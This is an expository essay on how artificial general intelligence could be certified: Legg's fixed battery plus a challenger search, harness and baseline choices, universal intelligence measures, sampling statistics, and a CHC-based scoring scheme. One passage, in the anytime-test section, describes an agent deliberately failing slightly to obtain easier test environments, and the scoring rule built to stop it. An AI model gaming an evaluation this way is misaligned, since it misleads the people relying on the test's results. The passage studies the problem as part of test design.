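# Certifying artificial general intelligence with a fixed test battery and open-ended challenges

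## The two-stage procedure and what it leaves unspecified

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose range of abilities matches that of people. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). Legg had a field of research in mind, but people soon began to ask when AGI would arrive. Answering that requires a definition and, eventually, a test. Researchers have proposed many tests but agreed on none, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

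Certifying a system as "general" is difficult because any list of tests is finite, and a system can pass every test on the list and still fail at something almost anyone can do. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI describes a case of this kind from July 2026. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. Yet it scored low on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve every game in the set, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. OpenAI then tripled the model's score by changing two settings in the software around it. The model's earlier successes had not ruled out this failure,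 which was partly due to how the testers had set up the test.

Legg proposes to address the general difficulty by testing in two stages. The system must first match people on a large set of cognitive tasks. People then search for any other cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot, and the system fails if they find one.

### The proposal in 2023 and in 2025

Legg sketched the idea in a 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, when Dwarkesh Patel asked him how to measure progress towards AGI concretely. He defined an AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do, and possibly more. Testing for that, he said, requires many different measurements across the breadth of human cognitive tasks, and some sense of how well people do on each. He acknowledged that no such collection will ever be complete, because people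 can do too many things. He therefore added that once the system has met human performance across a good range of tests, people must try and fail to come up with new tasks on which it falls short.

He did not claim that this would prove there was no gap. He told Patel it was still conceivable that people could do something the machine can't, but if nobody can find it with some effort, then "for all practical purposes, you have an AGI". A few minutes later he was even more cautious, saying "we're probably there."

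Legg gave a more elaborate version to Hannah Fry in December 2025, in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025). The first stage is now a suite of perhaps thousands of tasks on which the testers know typical human performance. A system that fails any one of them does not meet the definition. If it passes them all, a team of people gets "a month or two" to find something cognitive that "we believe people can typically do" and that the system fails at. They may use any method, including looking inside the system. If they find such a failure, the system is not an AGI. If they have found none after a few months, Legg would call it an AGI for most practical purposes, because failures have become too hard to find even for a team looking for them.

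The procedure tests the claim that a system can do every cognitive task that people can typically do. A single failure in either stage can refute this claim, but no number of successes can prove it, so a pass is always provisional. The second stage looks for failures that the first might miss. The designers of a test suite have to guess in advance where a system might be weak, and a developer can prepare for the kinds of task they are known to favour. A challenger instead starts from the particular system and follows up whatever looks odd.

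The drawback is that the result "nobody could find a failure" depends on the searchers as well as the system. A lazy team and a brilliant team can return the same report, but only the brilliant team's report is strong evidence about the system.

### Minimal AGI, full AGI and the million dollars

The procedure is a test for what Legg calls minimal AGI, a system that can do at least the cognitive things people can typically do. He defends the bar from both sides. Set it lower, and the system will fail at things we expect of people, so it feels wrong to say we have arrived. Set it higher, and we demand things that many people can't do, although we credit those people with general intelligence. (His doctoral work had aimed at a purely mathematical measure of intelligence; by 2023 he had come to regard human intelligence as the natural reference point.)

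Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as a new theory in physics or a great symphony. Legg distinguishes typical from exceptional abilities because a machine can have all the former and still lack the latter. Artificial superintelligence goes beyond full AGI, and Legg admits that every definition of it he has tried has run into significant problems.

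It is not obvious how the two-stage procedure would carry over to full AGI. Testers can measure how well several hundred adults count the objects in a picture, but they can't run the same kind of test on founding quantum mechanics. A challenger could object that the system hasn't matched some great achievement, but almost no human has either, and no one can repeat the task of devising a new theory under the same conditions.

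Both interviewers suggested simpler tests to Legg. Patel asked about beating Minecraft from start to finish, or getting a perfect score on MMLU, a widely used benchmark for language models. Legg replied that "there is no one thing that would do it". Fry's suggestions included Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 questions across academic subjects, along with a robot cook that can work in an unfamiliar kitchen and an AI that turns $100,000 into a million dollars.

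Legg's objections to the million-dollar test imply that it is both too hard and too easy as a criterion for minimal AGI. He says that many people would struggle to pass it, so a system with every ability of an ordinary person might fail too. That would be a false fail, which means refusing to certify a system that has no disqualifying gap. He also says that a trading algorithm might pass and be able to do nothing else. That would be a false pass, which means certifying a system that still has a disqualifying gap.

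A longer checklist of ordinary tasks avoids the first complaint but not the second. Legg told Fry that somebody might build a system for any particular set of tasks and find that it still fails at basic things almost anybody can do. That objection also applies to the thousands of tasks in his own first stage, which is presumably why he adds a second stage.

### One system, from submission to verdict

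Suppose a company submits a system called Osprey.

The testers begin with a fixed battery, a set of tests that they chose before examining the system and for which they have human results. The battery might contain 3,000 tasks. One could be to look at a red car close by and a blue car far off and say which is really bigger. Another could be to count the lines that meet at one point in a diagram of points and connecting lines. Legg gave Fry both as examples of things that people find easy but AI systems had struggled with.

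Osprey gets everything right, and the testers first wonder whether it has seen the answers. If the tasks were on the web when the developers gathered their training data, Osprey could have learned the answers without acquiring the ability. The presence of test items or their solutions in a system's training data is called contamination. The standard precaution is a held-out test, whose items the testers keep private. Burnell and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group that includes Legg, want held-out tests for this reason and point out that many good existing benchmarks are fully public.

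Osprey has to beat a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. The conditions matter as much as the people, and Burnell and colleagues ask for the same instructions, response format and access to tools on both sides. Even a careful baseline contains choices that a reader could easily miss. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. For each level of each game, it then took the median number of actions among the players who completed that level. This leaves out players who got stuck, so the baseline is the performance of a typical successful player, which is somewhat harder to beat than that of a typical player.

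The procedure also leaves the harness unspecified. This is the software around a model that feeds it a task, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. The ARC-AGI-3 results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra suggest that the choice of harness matters. ARC Prize ran the model in a standard harness, the same for every company's models, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. It also ran the model in a second harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent in the standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the second. At the "low" setting for reasoning effort the gap was wider, 17.5 per cent against 98.0. If the pass mark had fallen between the two harnesses' scores, the choice of harness would have decided whether Astra was certified.

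Even if Osprey clears the battery, that would not be enough to certify it as AGI. ARC Prize, commenting on Astra's near-perfect score, said that it does not regard saturating the benchmark as proof of AGI, because the games have a narrow scope, fixed rules and definite goals. A battery of 3,000 tasks covers much more ground, but its coverage is also limited.

Six challengers get two months with Osprey and full access to its workings. One of them reads its stored notes and sees that they record plenty of facts but hardly any tactics. She invents a card game, teaches it to Osprey over an afternoon, and comes back every day for a week. Osprey recites the rules perfectly but plays as badly on Friday as it did on Monday.

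Her candidate task now goes to the arbiter, the person or body that decides whether a task is admissible and whether the system passed it. The task is surely cognitive. She believes people can typically do it, and Legg's wording asks only for what "we believe people can typically do", but the arbiter would be wise to check. Fifty adults learn the game, and forty-six of them play better by the end of the week. Osprey fails the task, and by Legg's rule that settles the matter, however good its other results.

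The arbiter could still have been wrong. If the harness had been wiping part of Osprey's memory every night, the set-up would have been at fault, much as it partly was for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the verdict might have been a false fail. If the challenger had spent her week on something else, the team might have found nothing, and Osprey would then have been certified regardless of its performance at card games.

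### The settings

Legg's description leaves out many details that the story had to supply to reach a verdict on Osprey. He was talking on podcasts, not drafting a standard, so the omissions aren't a fault. But filling them in differently can change the verdict on the same machine.

The procedure does not specify which people it means. ARC Prize used unselected members of the public. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which adapts the test batteries that psychologists use on people, sets its standard at a well-educated adult. A task that most people in one of these groups can do may be beyond most people in another, so failing it may disqualify a system under one standard, while the task may be inadmissible under another.

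Legg has described the pass mark inconsistently. In *No Virginia AGI is not imminent*, Gary Marcus quotes a social media post in which Legg set the bar at beating the typical person on "virtually all cognitive tasks" within ordinary human reach. That wording allows a few failures, while the rule Legg gave Fry allows none. Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims that AGI is near, complained that the post moved the goalposts from a definition he and Legg had discussed the year before.

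The strict rule also fits poorly with Legg's reason for choosing a low bar, which was that he didn't want to demand things that many people can't do. If 95 per cent of adults can do each of the 3,000 tasks in the battery, the average adult fails 150 of them, and perhaps nobody can do them all, even though few people would fail any particular one. Legg also told Fry that a minimal AGI no longer fails in ways that would surprise us in a person. That seems a gentler standard, since it surprises no one when an adult can't do a few things that most people can.

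A capable system could also fail the battery by chance. Burnell and colleagues note that today's systems can give very different results when they repeat the same task. If a system succeeded on 99.9 per cent of attempts at every task, and its failures were independent, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of attempting 3,000 tasks once each without a failure. Testers can reduce this risk by allowing several attempts or by scoring each task over many items, but then they have to specify how many, and what score counts as a pass.

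The procedure does not specify which tools the system may use. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system with its built-in tools, but they concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. In their example, a system that can search the internet during a test of memory for historical events shows only that it can search. At a minimum, they require that human participants get whatever tools the testers expect the AI to use. ARC Prize's participants had no scratch pad and could not run code, so when it tried Astra in a third harness that did let the model write and run programs, it treated the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools. If challengers in Legg's second stage may do whatever they like, it is also unclear whether they may switch off Osprey's long-term memory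 and then report that it forgets things.

Legg also doesn't say who recruits the challengers. The developer's own staff know best where the weak spots are, but they have the most to lose by finding them. Outsiders have no such stake, but they can look inside the system only if the developer lets them, and companies often don't disclose how their systems work. Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both the test tasks and the results. The search for failures needs more than such an audit, because an auditor can check a reported failure much more easily than detect one that nobody looked for.

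The stopping rule is similarly vague. The same answer gives the time limit first as "a month or two" and then as "a few months", without specifying the number of people or the budget. A two-month search by six people in their evenings would be very different from one by a thousand people working full time. An outsider could learn more from the number and variety of tasks the challengers tried than from how long they searched.

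Finally, the developer may repair the failure and come back, and the repair can be quite targeted. Legg told Fry that when developers collect data that calls for visual reasoning, models learn to do it. Osprey's makers could gather records of people getting better at card games and return in the spring with a system that does the same. The challengers would then need fresh tasks of the same family to tell whether the system can improve with practice or can only improve at cards. The new version would also have to sit the battery again, since it is a different system and the repair may have broken something else. The AGI Society makes a related point about Astra. OpenAI had credited a proposed mathematical proof to a stronger internal model, and the abilities that several systems show between them can't all be credited to any one system.

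Unlimited retries would also weaken the second stage. Under Legg's rule, one discovered gap is enough to fail a system, so each search can end with the developer learning of a single gap and fixing it. Suppose Osprey has so many gaps that these repairs barely reduce the number left, and each two-month search has an 80 per cent chance of finding one. If the developer can keep trying, Osprey has about an 89 per cent chance of passing within ten attempts.

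## What theory says a finite test can show

The verdict from a fixed battery might depend on which tasks were chosen. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to avoid that choice in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) by proposing to score a system on every task that a computer program could generate. Nobody can run their measure as a test, and some of the obstacles also limit what a battery of 3,000 tasks can show.

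### Scoring a system on every task at once

Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence, mostly from psychologists, and condensed them into one, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They formalized this as an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and pays the agent a dollar for guessing the number of heads. The agent should always guess one if the coins are fair, but if they are heavily biased, a good agent learns this after a while and changes its guess. Chess or a school exam would fit the same scheme, because the environment's rewards define the goal.

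The agent's universal intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. The sum, Σ, covers every environment that a program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The environment's weight in the sum is 2^(−K(μ)). Each extra bit halves this weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

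The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, an intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of the measure's breadth but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

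The measure ranks some simple cases sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats it, scores higher because it can gain some reward in a great many environments.

But no one can calculate the score. To be sure that a program is the shortest, you would have to know that no shorter program would eventually produce the same result, and no general method can determine that. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable" and say that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. No one knows what a person would score, either. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would do very well, given how much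 of the brain is specialised for the human senses.

### The choice comes back

A deeper problem is that "the shortest program" depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Suppose that on one machine a maze takes 10 bits to describe and a card game takes 20. On another machine, with a pack of cards built in, those lengths could be reversed. The maze would then count 1,024 times as much as the card game on the first machine, but only 1/1,024 as much on the second.

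Switching machines changes the minimum length of any program by at most a fixed number of bits. That does little harm for many purposes, but in this measure it can change the weights by up to a fixed factor, which can be huge. Legg and Hutter knew that switching machines could reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as both machines were simple.

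*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. It considers an environment in which one first action brings full reward for ever and another brings none. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight, so an agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001 depending on its first move, whatever else it can do. The paper also shows that for any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, there is a machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as you like. AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own machine, can score close to the minimum on another.

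Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of which machines are natural. They discuss an attempt to identify natural machines by how easily machines can simulate one another, which failed because the probability distribution it required does not exist. They conclude that the intelligence score is "entirely subjective".

Legg gave much the same reason for returning to human tasks. In the 2023 interview with Patel, which the podcast Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast as *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg*, he called the reference machine a "free parameter" and an unresolved part of the problem. Since one has to be chosen, he thought it natural to emphasise the kinds of environment people live in. We know human intelligence is possible and powerful, and a machine that matched it would matter economically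 and philosophically.

That seems reasonable, but it gives up the original aim. Choosing a reference machine means deciding how much each task counts, and so does writing a battery. With a battery, the decision is at least visible, since anyone can read the list of tasks and object to what it leaves out.

### A version that can be run

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, tried to turn the mathematical approach into a test. They couldn't draw environments at random according to Legg and Hutter's weights, because the same trivial ones would keep turning up. By their estimate, the 16 or so simplest environments carry about 95 per cent of the weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes a similar criticism, that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex.

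Their solution, the anytime test, first replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure, which adds the length of the environment's program to the logarithm of the longest time it needs to respond within a set number of turns. A short program that takes hours to respond therefore no longer counts as simple. They also discard environments that can't be used to distinguish between agents, such as those where the agent's actions stop affecting its reward. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and the remaining environments must be balanced so that an agent acting at random averages zero.

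The test then adapts to the system taking it. It begins with the simplest environments and a time limit of one microsecond. The limit grows by half after every round, so a system that needs a second to act has enough time after about 35 rounds, only a few seconds into the test. The next environment is more complex if the reward was positive and simpler if it was negative. No environment appears twice. The examiner can stop at any point and take the average reward so far as the score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs.

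Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also considered how an agent might cheat. It could do well in an easy environment, then fail slightly on purpose to get another easy one. They made the drop in difficulty proportional to the negative reward, so an agent can only get a much easier environment by scoring badly.

The test excludes environments with dead ends, such as a draughts position in which every move loses, unless the examiner changes the scoring to reward a slower defeat. The results still depend on the choice of reference machine, although its influence should shrink as the test gets longer. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe did not know how long a person would need to be tested for a good assessment, or whether that would be practical.

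The greatest drawback of randomly generated environments for certifying AGI is that they differ so much from the things people do. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe do not expect their generator to produce draughts, let alone an environment with other intelligent beings, even though other people and animals make up much of the complexity people have to cope with. They suggest deliberately adding other agents to the environments. That may well be sensible, but somebody then has to choose the agents. They also defend the abstract environments by analogy with IQ tests, which measure people's intelligence without observing their success in real life. But this inference from puzzles to everything else is in doubt for a machine that may have been built to do well on puzzles.

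### What 3,000 passes support

If no measure can cover every task, testers have to work with a sample. Legg and Hutter compared this with testing whether a sequence of digits is random. A random sequence has no significant regularity, but nobody can check for every possible regularity, so in practice people run many statistical tests. A sequence that passes them all may still have a pattern that none of them detects, and someone who knew the tests could construct such a sequence. Legg and Hutter concluded that one should keep the strong definition and look for better tests, rather than define randomness as passing the existing ones. Legg's later procedure likewise treats the battery only as a way of checking.

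Under generous assumptions, testers can calculate what a perfect score shows about a system's failure rate. The figures in the rest of this section are illustrations, not measurements. Suppose the testers draw 3,000 tasks at random from a large population of tasks, and the system passes them all. A system that fails on a fraction p of the population has a chance of about (1 − p)^3000 of doing this, which is about 5 per cent when p is 0.1 per cent. Statisticians would therefore put the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.1 per cent, meaning that any system with a higher failure rate would have at least a 95 per cent chance of failing one or more of the tasks.

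That is good evidence of reliability. If the average adult fails 5 per cent of such tasks, the system is almost certainly doing better than the average adult. But it is poor evidence that the system has no gap. In a population of a million tasks, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent means 1,000 failures, and under Legg's rule a single one would disqualify the system. Enlarging the battery helps only slowly. If the system failed just one task in the million, the testers would have to try 950,000 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

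The bound also doesn't show what the failures have in common. They might be a thousand unrelated oddities of the kind any person has, or they might all be tasks that require improving with practice, like the card game at which the imaginary system Osprey failed. In the second case, the system could lack an entire ability, and the battery would still have a 5 per cent chance of missing all thousand tasks.

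All this assumes a population of tasks to draw from, and no one has agreed on one. It isn't even clear how to count tasks. Adding two numbers might be one task, or as many tasks as there are pairs of numbers. If a tester lists 900,000 sums separately, a system that is good at arithmetic will have a low failure rate however badly it does at everything else. Dividing up the tasks differently changes the failure rate without changing the system, much as switching reference machines changes a system's score on the mathematical measure.

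Real batteries are not random samples. Test designers pick tasks that they have thought of, that fit into a testing session and that someone can mark. The bound of 0.1 per cent would then apply, at best, to further tasks produced in the same way. It would not cover a task that takes a week, or one that no one has thought to write down.

### What an empty search supports

Challengers do not pick tasks at random either, since they choose tasks they expect the system to fail. A random battery will almost certainly miss a gap that affects one task in a million, but a person who suspects where it lies might find it in an afternoon. We therefore cannot use the sampling bound to judge challengers' work, and must instead consider how likely they were to find a gap if one existed.

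In a hypothetical group of 100 systems that have reached the challenge stage, half have a disqualifying gap. A team of challengers has an 80 per cent chance of finding a gap where one exists, so it exposes 40 of the 50 defective systems and misses 10. Assuming it raises no false alarms, it finds nothing wrong with the 50 sound systems. The team therefore finds no gap in 60 systems, 10 of which have one. After one search that finds nothing, there is still a 17 per cent chance that the system should have failed.

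If a second team is just as good and its chances are independent of the first team's, it exposes 8 of the remaining 10 defective systems, which leaves 2 among 52, or about 4 per cent. But if it has the same training as the first team and tries the same sorts of task, it may miss the same 10 systems. The chance of a gap would then stay at 17 per cent, and a third and fourth team of the same kind would do no better. Something in between is more likely. If the second team has a 30 per cent chance of catching what the first one missed, the chance of a gap falls only to about 12 per cent.

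Ten teams of machine-learning engineers may therefore be less useful than one team of engineers and one of, say, nursery teachers. The organisers would do better to recruit people who disagree about where machines are weak than to extend the deadline.

The answers depend heavily on the starting numbers. If a team with only a 10 per cent chance of finding a gap found nothing, the probability of a gap would be 47 per cent, barely below its starting value. If 90 of the 100 systems had gaps at the outset and the good team found nothing, the chance of a gap would still be 64 per cent, and a second independent search that also found nothing would lower it to 26 per cent. A sceptic and an enthusiast who read the same report could therefore agree about the quality of the team and reasonably disagree about whether to certify.

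A clean battery ought to bring them closer together, but perhaps not by much. A random battery of 3,000 tasks would miss a gap that affects 100 tasks in a million about 74 per cent of the time, so passing the battery would lower a 50 per cent probability of such a gap only to about 43 per cent. If the good team then searched and found nothing, the probability would fall to 13 per cent, so for narrow gaps most of the evidence comes from the challengers.

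Nobody knows whether 80 per cent is realistic for any actual team. The organisers could try to measure a team's detection rate by removing an ability from some of the systems it examines, without saying which systems or which ability, and counting how many it catches. This would at least expose a lazy team, but it would probably overestimate a diligent team's rate, because the organisers can plant only the gaps they can imagine.

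### Testing for learning instead

So far, generality has meant success over a very long list of tasks. Some researchers reject this definition and consider a system general if it learns in the right way, whatever it can do at the moment.

In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022), who develops a reasoning system called NARS, sorts intelligence tests by what a system must do. Some tests use a single task, such as proving theorems, and others use a selection of tasks covering different abilities. A few theoretical measures, including Legg and Hutter's, cover all tasks. A test can also target the ability to acquire new skills, which Wang calls the meta-level, rather than any particular skill. He separately distinguishes static testing, which uses the score itself, from dynamic testing, which uses the rate at which the score rises.

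Wang writes S(t) for a system's problem-solving ability at time t. S(t) is constant for an ordinary program, rises during training and then levels off for a typical machine-learning system, and keeps rising for a system that adapts throughout its life. Wang thinks the rate of improvement, S′(t), is closer to what we mean by intelligence, while S(t) is only skill. He argues that this distinction matters less among people of the same age, because they start from roughly similar innate abilities, so whoever knows more has probably learned faster. Computers have no common starting point, so a high score doesn't show how fast they learn.

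Suppose one system scores 90 on a new game on both Monday and Friday, while another improves from 40 to 70. If the human baseline is 85, the first system passes that item in a battery and the second fails. Wang would still call the second more intelligent, because only it has learned anything.

This is a good objection to a battery of short questions, but the procedure can answer much of it. Learning a simple game in a week is a task, so the testers can include it in the battery and score the improvement, or a challenger can propose it, as with Osprey's card game. Legg can hardly object, since he and Hutter argued for dynamic tests in 2007, and their measure rewards agents for learning quickly in unfamiliar environments.

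Tests of learning are slow. If each takes a week, the testers may manage 30 instead of 3,000. If a system learned all 30 new games, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be about 9.5 per cent, even if the games were a random sample of everything that people can learn. Testers who measure learning therefore have less evidence about the ability that Wang considers most important.

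One could try to test for learning more directly, with tasks so basic that no knowledge of the world would help. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (Šprogar, 2025) proposes twelve requirements that any generally intelligent system is supposed to meet, and a set of tests for them, the Artificial General Intelligence Testbed (AGITB). The system receives a stream of ten-bit signals with no stated meaning and has to predict the next one. In one test, a single bit fires every seventh step, and later every eighth, so the system has to adjust. In another, it sees patterns move one place to the right at each step, then has to predict the movement of a pattern it has never seen. Most tests use random inputs, and Šprogar repeats each of these 5,000 times. The system has to succeed every time and on all twelve tests.

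A failure is supposed to rule out general intelligence, but a pass does not prove it. The best evidence for this comes from Šprogar himself. He built a learner from a small neural network, some statistics about which signals follow which, a rule for switching between them, and a built-in preference for explaining changes as shifts. After he tuned it against its failures, it passed all twelve tests, though by his own account it "is not intelligent in any meaningful sense". The learner is a real counterpart to the sequence that passes every randomness test on a list without being random.

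A failure may not prove much either. One requirement is that a system start with no knowledge of its environment. Large language models don't meet it, because they learn from vast amounts of text before anyone tests them. Adult humans don't meet it either, and Šprogar suggests that people plausibly meet it only when their brains begin to develop. He says a plainly unintelligent system that met all twelve requirements would refute his hypothesis, but that would only show that the requirements are not sufficient, which he already grants. To show that a requirement is unnecessary, we would need a generally intelligent system that fails it, and we would need some other test of general intelligence to recognise that system.

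Testers also can't enforce the ban on prior knowledge from outside the system. They can confirm that two fresh copies of it behave alike, but the copies would also behave alike if both came with the same knowledge installed. Šprogar concludes that no test can detect such knowledge.

All this supports the usual reply to people who want to test how a system learns, which is that an outside examiner can observe only its behaviour, and its behaviour on unfamiliar tasks is the most informative. Wang partly agrees. He thinks intelligence is a meta-level property, but accepts that every practical test has to use concrete problems, so each test provides some evidence and none is conclusive. Legg and Hutter went further in answering the philosopher Ned Block, who had imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. They said that if a system performs well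 across a wide enough range of environments, they do not care whether it uses a clever algorithm or a table.

That answer works for a measure that covers all environments, because a table good enough to succeed in them would be as useful as a capable system. It doesn't work for a finite test, because a table with 3,000 entries would get full marks on a battery of 3,000 questions and be useless for anything else. A capable system would also do well on new questions, but to test this, someone has to know what went into the system, because the examiner can't tell from its behaviour alone which questions are new to it.

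Legg's challengers may look inside the system as well as observe its behaviour. If they found an enormous table of stored answers in Osprey, that alone would not disqualify it, but they would know what kind of task to try.

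## Fixed batteries drawn from the study of human cognition

One way to choose the tasks in a battery is to draw on the abilities psychologists have identified in more than a century of testing people. A battery with tasks for every known human ability could still miss something, but it wouldn't test one ability, such as arithmetic, many times over while leaving out another, such as memory.

AI researchers were already trying this before large language models existed. Researchers at a 2009 workshop worked on a roadmap to human-level AGI, which Adams, Arel, Bach and colleagues published in 2012. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* lists areas of competence such as perception, memory, planning and social interaction, and suggests scenarios for testing them, including learning unfamiliar video games and taking part in a preschool. The roadmap was mainly a research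 agenda, and nobody could have used it as it stood to certify a system.

A more developed proposal, published in October 2025, included scores for real systems but no new measurements of people. Another, published in March 2026, included a plan for measuring people but no scores.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote *A Definition of AGI* with 32 co-authors, including Gary Marcus. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range of its cognitive abilities and in its skill at each.

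Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which rests largely on factor analysis. Researchers give many people many different tests and see which scores rise and fall together. People who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on another, for example, but may be no better than average at rotating shapes in their heads. Researchers then use factor analysis to find a small number of underlying abilities that would account for such patterns. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow abilities such as scanning a maze for a path at the bottom. Most of the major intelligence tests that clinicians use now follow the theory to some extent. The paper refers readers to the theory's critics. One of the paper's co-authors, Kevin McGrew, is a leading advocate of the theory.

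Hendrycks and his co-authors chose ten broad abilities and made each worth up to 10 per cent of the total score. They count a system that scores 100 per cent as an AGI. The table gives an example task for each ability and the scores they published for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
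| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; answer without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
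| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two invented words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each score is the sum of points for narrower abilities. General knowledge has five parts worth 2 per cent each: common sense, science, social science, history and culture. To earn the common-sense points, a system must score above 85 per cent on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, and above 80 per cent on a set about ordinary moral judgements. There is no partial credit. In science, a system can earn one point by getting the top mark in physics, chemistry or biology in the Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils sit at school. Top marks in a second subject earn the other point.

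Because of these caps, the score does not measure ability beyond the level that earns full points in each area. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics, so GPT-5.6 Sol, which later solved the cycle double cover conjecture, could not have scored higher in that area.

GPT-5's total was 30 points higher than GPT-4's. On-the-spot reasoning contributed seven of those points, and mathematics and auditory processing contributed six each. The two models scored the same on memory storage, memory retrieval and speed. Both scored zero on storage, which is the ability to take in something new and still remember it later. The storage tests are tasks an office worker does easily, such as remembering the plot of a film from last weekend or applying a new balance sheet format that colleagues agreed on a few days ago.

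### What a total can hide

*A Definition of AGI* gives the example of a system that scores 90 per cent but has "amnesia", because it gets full marks for everything except long-term memory storage, where it gets zero. A system that scored nine out of ten for every ability would have the same total but only minor weaknesses. The paper recommends publishing the cognitive profile, which shows the result for each ability, as well as the total.

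A system could score 99 per cent and still be unable to plan, because planning is worth only 1 per cent of the total. The same is true of adaptation, which the battery tests with a card-sorting task where the player has to work out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

The authors weight all ten abilities equally to favour breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. If memory storage counted for 30 per cent and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would drop from 57 per cent to 44. The authors also compare a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest part. Taken literally, that would mean scoring a system by its lowest ability. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both get zero, which seems unhelpful for two models that differ so much.

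The weights don't affect certification, though, because a system can reach 100 per cent only by getting every point. They do affect claims that a system is "57 per cent of the way to AGI", and extrapolations from scores of 27 and 57 to the date when some model will reach 100. It is probably best to ignore both.

### Tasks without fixed questions

The definition by Hendrycks and his co-authors describes tasks, illustrates them and sometimes names a score on an existing benchmark. They stress that it is neither a dataset nor an automatic evaluation, and they leave people to test systems by hand, using the best tests available at the time. They chose this approach because, they say, a dataset usually covers only part of the ability it is meant to test. For the same reason, they usually treat a good benchmark score as necessary but not sufficient for passing a task.

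This should stop the definition from going out of date when models saturate a particular benchmark. The drawback is that two testers can give the same system different scores. The authors accept this too, and suggest that readers decide whether a grader's judgements look reasonable. That is fine for a rough public estimate of progress, but it would be awkward for a certificate, because a developer and a critic could both follow the instructions and arrive at 100 per cent and 97 per cent. To use the definition as the first stage of Legg's procedure, testers would have to fix the questions and marking rules before seeing the system's answers.

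Fixed batteries would also need human results. Burnell and colleagues complain that existing proposals, including this one, lack robust comparisons with people. Only some of the pass marks in this proposal come with human figures. A top mark in an Advanced Placement exam often puts a pupil at or above the 80th percentile of those who sit it, but the 85 per cent threshold on PIQA has no human figure.

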